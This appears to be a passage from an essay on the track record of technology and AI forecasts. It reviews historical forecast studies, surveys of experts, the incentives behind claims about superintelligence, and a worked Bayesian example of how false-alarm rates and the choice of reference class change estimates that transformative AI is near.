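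80,000 Hours reports that in a later filing, Anthropic says it has crossed the threshold, based on both its current pace and what it expects from its next models. Before reaching this point, the company had planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor all of its internal AI development. In the filing, it says only that it is evaluating the implications. On November 5, McCandlish had promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to the policy and what further safety measures it would take.

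## How technology forecasts have turned out, too early and too late

METR's assessment of Anthropic led several forecasters to bring forward their dates for superintelligence. Earlier forecasts about chess, radiology and driverless cars are reasons to be wary of such dates, but critics cite them because they failed. Someone else could cite cases in which the sceptics were wrong. A fairer test is to count how many forecasts on a whole list came true.

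### Counting the hits

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed a hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". About 45% had an average rating good enough to count as accurate. The experts rated the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication and the use of computers in business among the best, and the forecast of human hibernation among the worst.

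Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the entries in their list of forecasts. In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) considers a milder reading of that remark but concludes that they expected nearly all the forecasts to come true. If so, they were far more overconfident than untrained people answering general-knowledge questions, who are right 70 to 80% of the time when they say they are 90% sure.

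Kahn and Wiener did much better on computers and communication, where about 80% of their forecasts were correct. Similarly, the economist John Kay wrote in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have expected too much progress in materials, transport and medicines, and too little only in electronics. That is some reason to trust forecasts about AI more than forecasts about undersea colonies. But Kahn and Wiener's successful computer forecasts were about equipment and services, so they are little evidence about forecasts of machines that match the human mind.

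*The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions by Americans with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so, and technical expertise helped little, if at all. Predictions that things would stay the same did about as well as predictions of change. People were significantly worse at predicting a technology's effects than at predicting the technology itself. Radiology followed this pattern, and the finding is a reason to be more doubtful about step 5, from capable systems to a transformed world.

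In a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) took 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents, all looking at least ten years ahead, and could check 435 of them. A forecast with a single date succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that date, so a twenty-year forecast could miss by six years. By this standard, 152 forecasts (35%) succeeded, and the rate for technology forecasts was 37%.

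Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion. This favours METR's method over Simon's, because METR extends a numerical trend. But all but one of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single RAND study published in 1964, so the low figure may reflect that study's faults more than those of experts in general.

Mullins also found that long-range forecasts were as likely to be too late as too early. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) had reported the same for technology. Mullins could calculate an error in years only for the 236 of 423 forecasts in the statistical analysis whose events had happened. The comparison leaves out predictions that never came true, so it probably understates the optimism and may not contradict the common belief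 that technologists are always too optimistic.

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives reasons to doubt that anyone can learn much from studies like these, including the one by Mullins, which Open Philanthropy had paid for. Many forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 was that automation by 2000 would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", which might describe a program that does well only on IQ tests. Most forecasters did not state how confident they were. Nobody knows how hard the events were to predict either, so a 35% success rate could be excellent or terrible.

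Forecasters can also raise their hit rate by being cautious. In *Futurist predictions*, Dan Luu graded several well-known futurists and gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, mainly because Caplan made very conservative predictions and bet against other people's rash ones. Luu gave the inventor Ray Kurzweil 7%, while Kurzweil has claimed well over 70% for himself, so a score can depend heavily on who does the grading and which predictions they include.

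### Dates for human-level AI

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) studied 95 forecasts, made since 1950, of when machines would match human intelligence, and tested two popular explanations for how people choose such dates. The predicted dates were often fifty years apart.

The first claim is that forecasters want AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 forecasts for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the expected death. If people chose dates near the end of their own lives, older forecasters would expect AI much sooner than younger ones, but AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted waiting time in similar data.

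The second explanation is that human-level AI always seems about twenty years away, which is close enough to make the work seem important but too far off to embarrass the forecaster. This fit the forecasts better than the first explanation did, as 34% of what the paper called expert forecasts gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen forecasts that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala called this weak evidence that forecasters favour such dates.

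Their most quoted result, that experts' dates look just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that they had misread a column recording how each forecast was justified as a record of who was an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec therefore appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong sorted the forecasts again:

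| Group | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The people working most closely on human-level AI expected it soonest. They may have known more, or people who expect it soon may be more likely to work on it. The sample was also narrow. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts in one version of the collection came from either the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of 1990s futurists, or one series of interviews.

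He also doubts the usual story that researchers have promised human-level AI again and again. They made such promises mainly from 1956 to 1973, when Simon and Good made their forecasts. In 1962 Good guessed that the intelligence explosion would come in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. After 1973 most researchers became cautious. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, said in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years".

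The second boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about expert systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to narrow problems. One of them, which configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation, was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The collection of forecasts contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn colleagues against raising expectations too high. Investors in expert systems had reason to complain about hype, but the boom is weak evidence that experts keep predicting human-level AI.

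### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasts can also be too late because forecasters don't expect a trend to continue. In 2009 the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy, published a main scenario in which the world's solar capacity reached 244 gigawatts in 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The scenario assumed that governments would adopt no new policies, so it was not strictly a forecast. But the agency's later scenarios, which did allow for announced policies, also fell far short. They tended to show yearly installations levelling off, but installations kept rising because prices kept falling.

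Forecasters underestimated progress on MATH, a benchmark of problems from school mathematics contests. In August 2021, when the best model solved 7% of the problems, professional forecasters hired by the statistician Jacob Steinhardt predicted about 52% for mid-2025. Steinhardt was surprised that their forecast was so high, but Google's Minerva model reached 50.3% in June 2022. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), Steinhardt wrote that the first year's results were at the far upper end of what the forecasters had thought possible, and that the experts he talked to had also expected less. However, the forecasters overestimated progress on one of the four benchmarks they made predictions for, which tested how well models handle altered inputs.

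The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) also underestimated progress on MATH and two other benchmarks, MMLU and QuALITY. Williams cites a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems achieved one in July 2025.

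The Institute's panel of experts was more hopeful about research mathematics, but still too cautious. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the panel's median estimate of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Spread evenly over fifteen years, 60% is a chance of about 6% a year. A year later, Williams cited proofs of two of the problems. One was checked by computer and appeared to settle its problem. The other was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude, and Williams reports that others have independently verified it.

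One surprise of this kind would mean little, since events with a 6% chance do happen. But forecasters have now underestimated AI on several tests over several years, and a sceptic who relies on their low estimates should take that into account.

These errors concern problems with answers that a person or program can check. They show that forecasters expected gains in scores to slow too soon (step 3), but not that they underestimate how quickly AI will master unscored work or change the economy. An expert could greatly underestimate future mathematics scores and still be right, or even too optimistic, about AI in hospitals.

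Individual successes are also hard to interpret. Williams mentions a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026, which has held up surprisingly well. Kokotajlo deserves credit for writing it down in advance, but people pay attention to it partly because it did well, and among many forecasts some will do well by luck. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred in its first year.

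### What surveys of experts show

Forecasts in the largest surveys of AI researchers moved abruptly after ChatGPT appeared. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2060 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, that date was 2047, thirteen years earlier. But in the same survey, the combined forecast for when machines could do every occupation was 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many researchers had no settled view and were responding to the wording.

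The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel again in spring 2026, using a demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median panellist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Because these dates are conditional on that 80% chance, the experts' median implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

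Such medians can hide wide disagreement. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in experts' answers came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty. On the hardest problems of one programming benchmark, the median forecasts were low, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030. The Institute plans to identify the panellists who were most accurate on questions like this and look at what else they believe, which should be more useful than another median.

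The spring survey also came before METR's assessment of Anthropic and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. At least one of these has probably changed the panel's views.

### Who gains from the forecasts

Salvaggio points out that METR published its assessment of Anthropic about two weeks before the company planned to sell shares to the public, at a target valuation of $1.4 trillion. A claim that Claude is close to improving itself could help justify that valuation. He also says Anthropic commissioned the assessment and describes METR as close to the industry. Anthropic did not pay for the assessment, but investors saw METR's conclusion without most of the evidence.

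His better arguments do not depend on anyone's motives. One is his point that the tests favour easily checked answers. He also doubts that many copies of one model can keep improving one another, because they share the same training and will tend to converge on the same ideas. He compares this to the howl of a microphone placed too close to its own loudspeaker. In the shadow evaluation, agents kept pursuing failed approaches, which gives his doubt some support, although an AI company could deliberately train models to differ.

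In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its pace, and Altman said he agreed. Because a slowdown might hurt sales, these statements are some evidence that the two care about more than raising money. The evidence is limited, because the request has little effect on a company until its competitors or a government act on it, and a warning that a product is dangerously powerful also advertises the product. Statements in a share prospectus are somewhat better evidence of what a company believes, because investors can sue over misleading ones.

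Some people who dismiss the claims also have a stake in the debate. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, called talk of the singularity speculative and "made up", according to The Week. Nvidia sells most of the chips that AI developers use, so it gains from enthusiasm about AI but could lose if fear of superintelligence led governments to limit computing power. Gary Marcus, who says that no singularity will come this decade, has built much of his public reputation on criticising the methods behind current AI.

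Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by human superforecasters, has objected to reports about when AI will beat them. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues that the full survey results differ greatly from the published summary. The company may be right, but it could lose business if AI could do the same job for a few cents.

Someone's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, not evidence that it is false. Armstrong and Sotala checked the fear-of-death theory sensibly, by working out which dates that motive would produce and comparing them with the data. If money explained the early dates for superintelligence, people with nothing to sell should give later ones, and the Institute's panel does. But Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and was prepared to give up his shares to be able to criticise it, has given some of the earliest dates. He has a reputation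 to protect, as Marcus does, but money is a poor explanation for his view.

### "They were wrong before"

Williams answers the critics by arguing that people who expect superintelligence soon are "directionally correct", even if they are wrong about the speed. He thinks their record on AI's capabilities looks better than that of many critics.

That is probably true, but it is a much weaker claim than a date. Simon was right about the direction of computer chess but thirty years too early, and Hinton says his own forecast about radiology was right about direction. State of AI Report's *Predictions*, in which the annual industry review grades its own one-year forecasts, counts 30 of 57 as right and 8 as partly right, and attributes the misses more to timing than to direction. A forecast of direction is a good reason for governments to prepare for powerful AI, which is largely what Williams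 wants from it, but it can hardly fail without a date and does not show that superintelligence is near.

Critics make the opposite mistake when they treat the failure of earlier forecasts as proof that current ones are wrong. Past failures do matter, and a calculation with made-up numbers can show how.

Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance that transformative AI will arrive within ten years would expect it in 50 out of a thousand possible worlds like ours. If test scores surge in 90% of those 50 worlds, that makes 45 worlds with a surge. If scores also surge in 60% of the other 950, that makes 570 more. After seeing a surge, the person should then think the chance is 45 out of 615, or about 7%. If scores surge in only 10% of the other 950, the chance is 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

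The surge is equally impressive in both cases. The difference comes from the false-alarm rate, which is how often scores surge when transformative AI is not near. The starting probability also matters:

| Chance before the surge | After it, with 60% false alarms | With 30% | With 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| 20% | 27% | 43% | 69% |

This is why chess and expert systems are relevant to AI in 2026. Each surge in scores that was not followed by a transformation within ten years was a false alarm. The more common false alarms are, the less a new surge should raise the estimated probability that transformative AI is near. But they don't justify lowering that probability below what it was before the surge unless surges are more common when transformative AI is far away than when it is near, and nobody has given a reason to believe that.

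Estimating the rate from history requires choosing a reference class. If any striking advance on a well-known test or task counts as a surge, four of the six decades from 1956 to 2015 had one: the early game-playing and theorem-proving programs, expert systems, Deep Blue, and the image-recognition networks of the 2010s. With so few cases, a common correction is to add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives a rate of five in eight, or 63%. At that rate, someone who started at 5% would move to 7%.

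Muehlhauser's history suggests a stricter definition, under which a surge counts only if many leading researchers also expected human-level AI soon. The only clear example is then the period from 1956 to 1973, which overlaps two of the six decades. The corrected rate becomes three in eight, and the 5% rises to 11%.

A still narrower class would include only decades in which AI improved on many kinds of test at once, helped to solve famous open problems and measurably sped up AI research. No decade before 2016 qualifies. The corrected rate is then one in eight, and the probability rises to 27%. The same history and starting belief can therefore give 7%, 11% or 27%, depending only on which past events count as similar.

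None of these classes is obviously right. The broad class treats a chess program and a system that can write its successor's training code as the same kind of evidence, although the chess program could not speed up AI research. The narrow class is easy to abuse, because anyone can describe the present in enough detail to make it unprecedented. Enthusiasts in 1997 could have pointed out that no machine had beaten a world chess champion before. A feature should count only if there is a reason, stated before looking at the answer, to think that it brings transformative AI closer. Measured acceleration of AI research passes this test because step 4 depends on it, but the fame of a mathematical problem does not pass.

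Another weakness of the narrow class is that it has no earlier examples, so its false-alarm rate of one in eight comes entirely from the correction. Nobody can confirm the 90% from history either, whichever class one chooses, because nobody has yet observed a period that turned out to be shortly before transformative AI.
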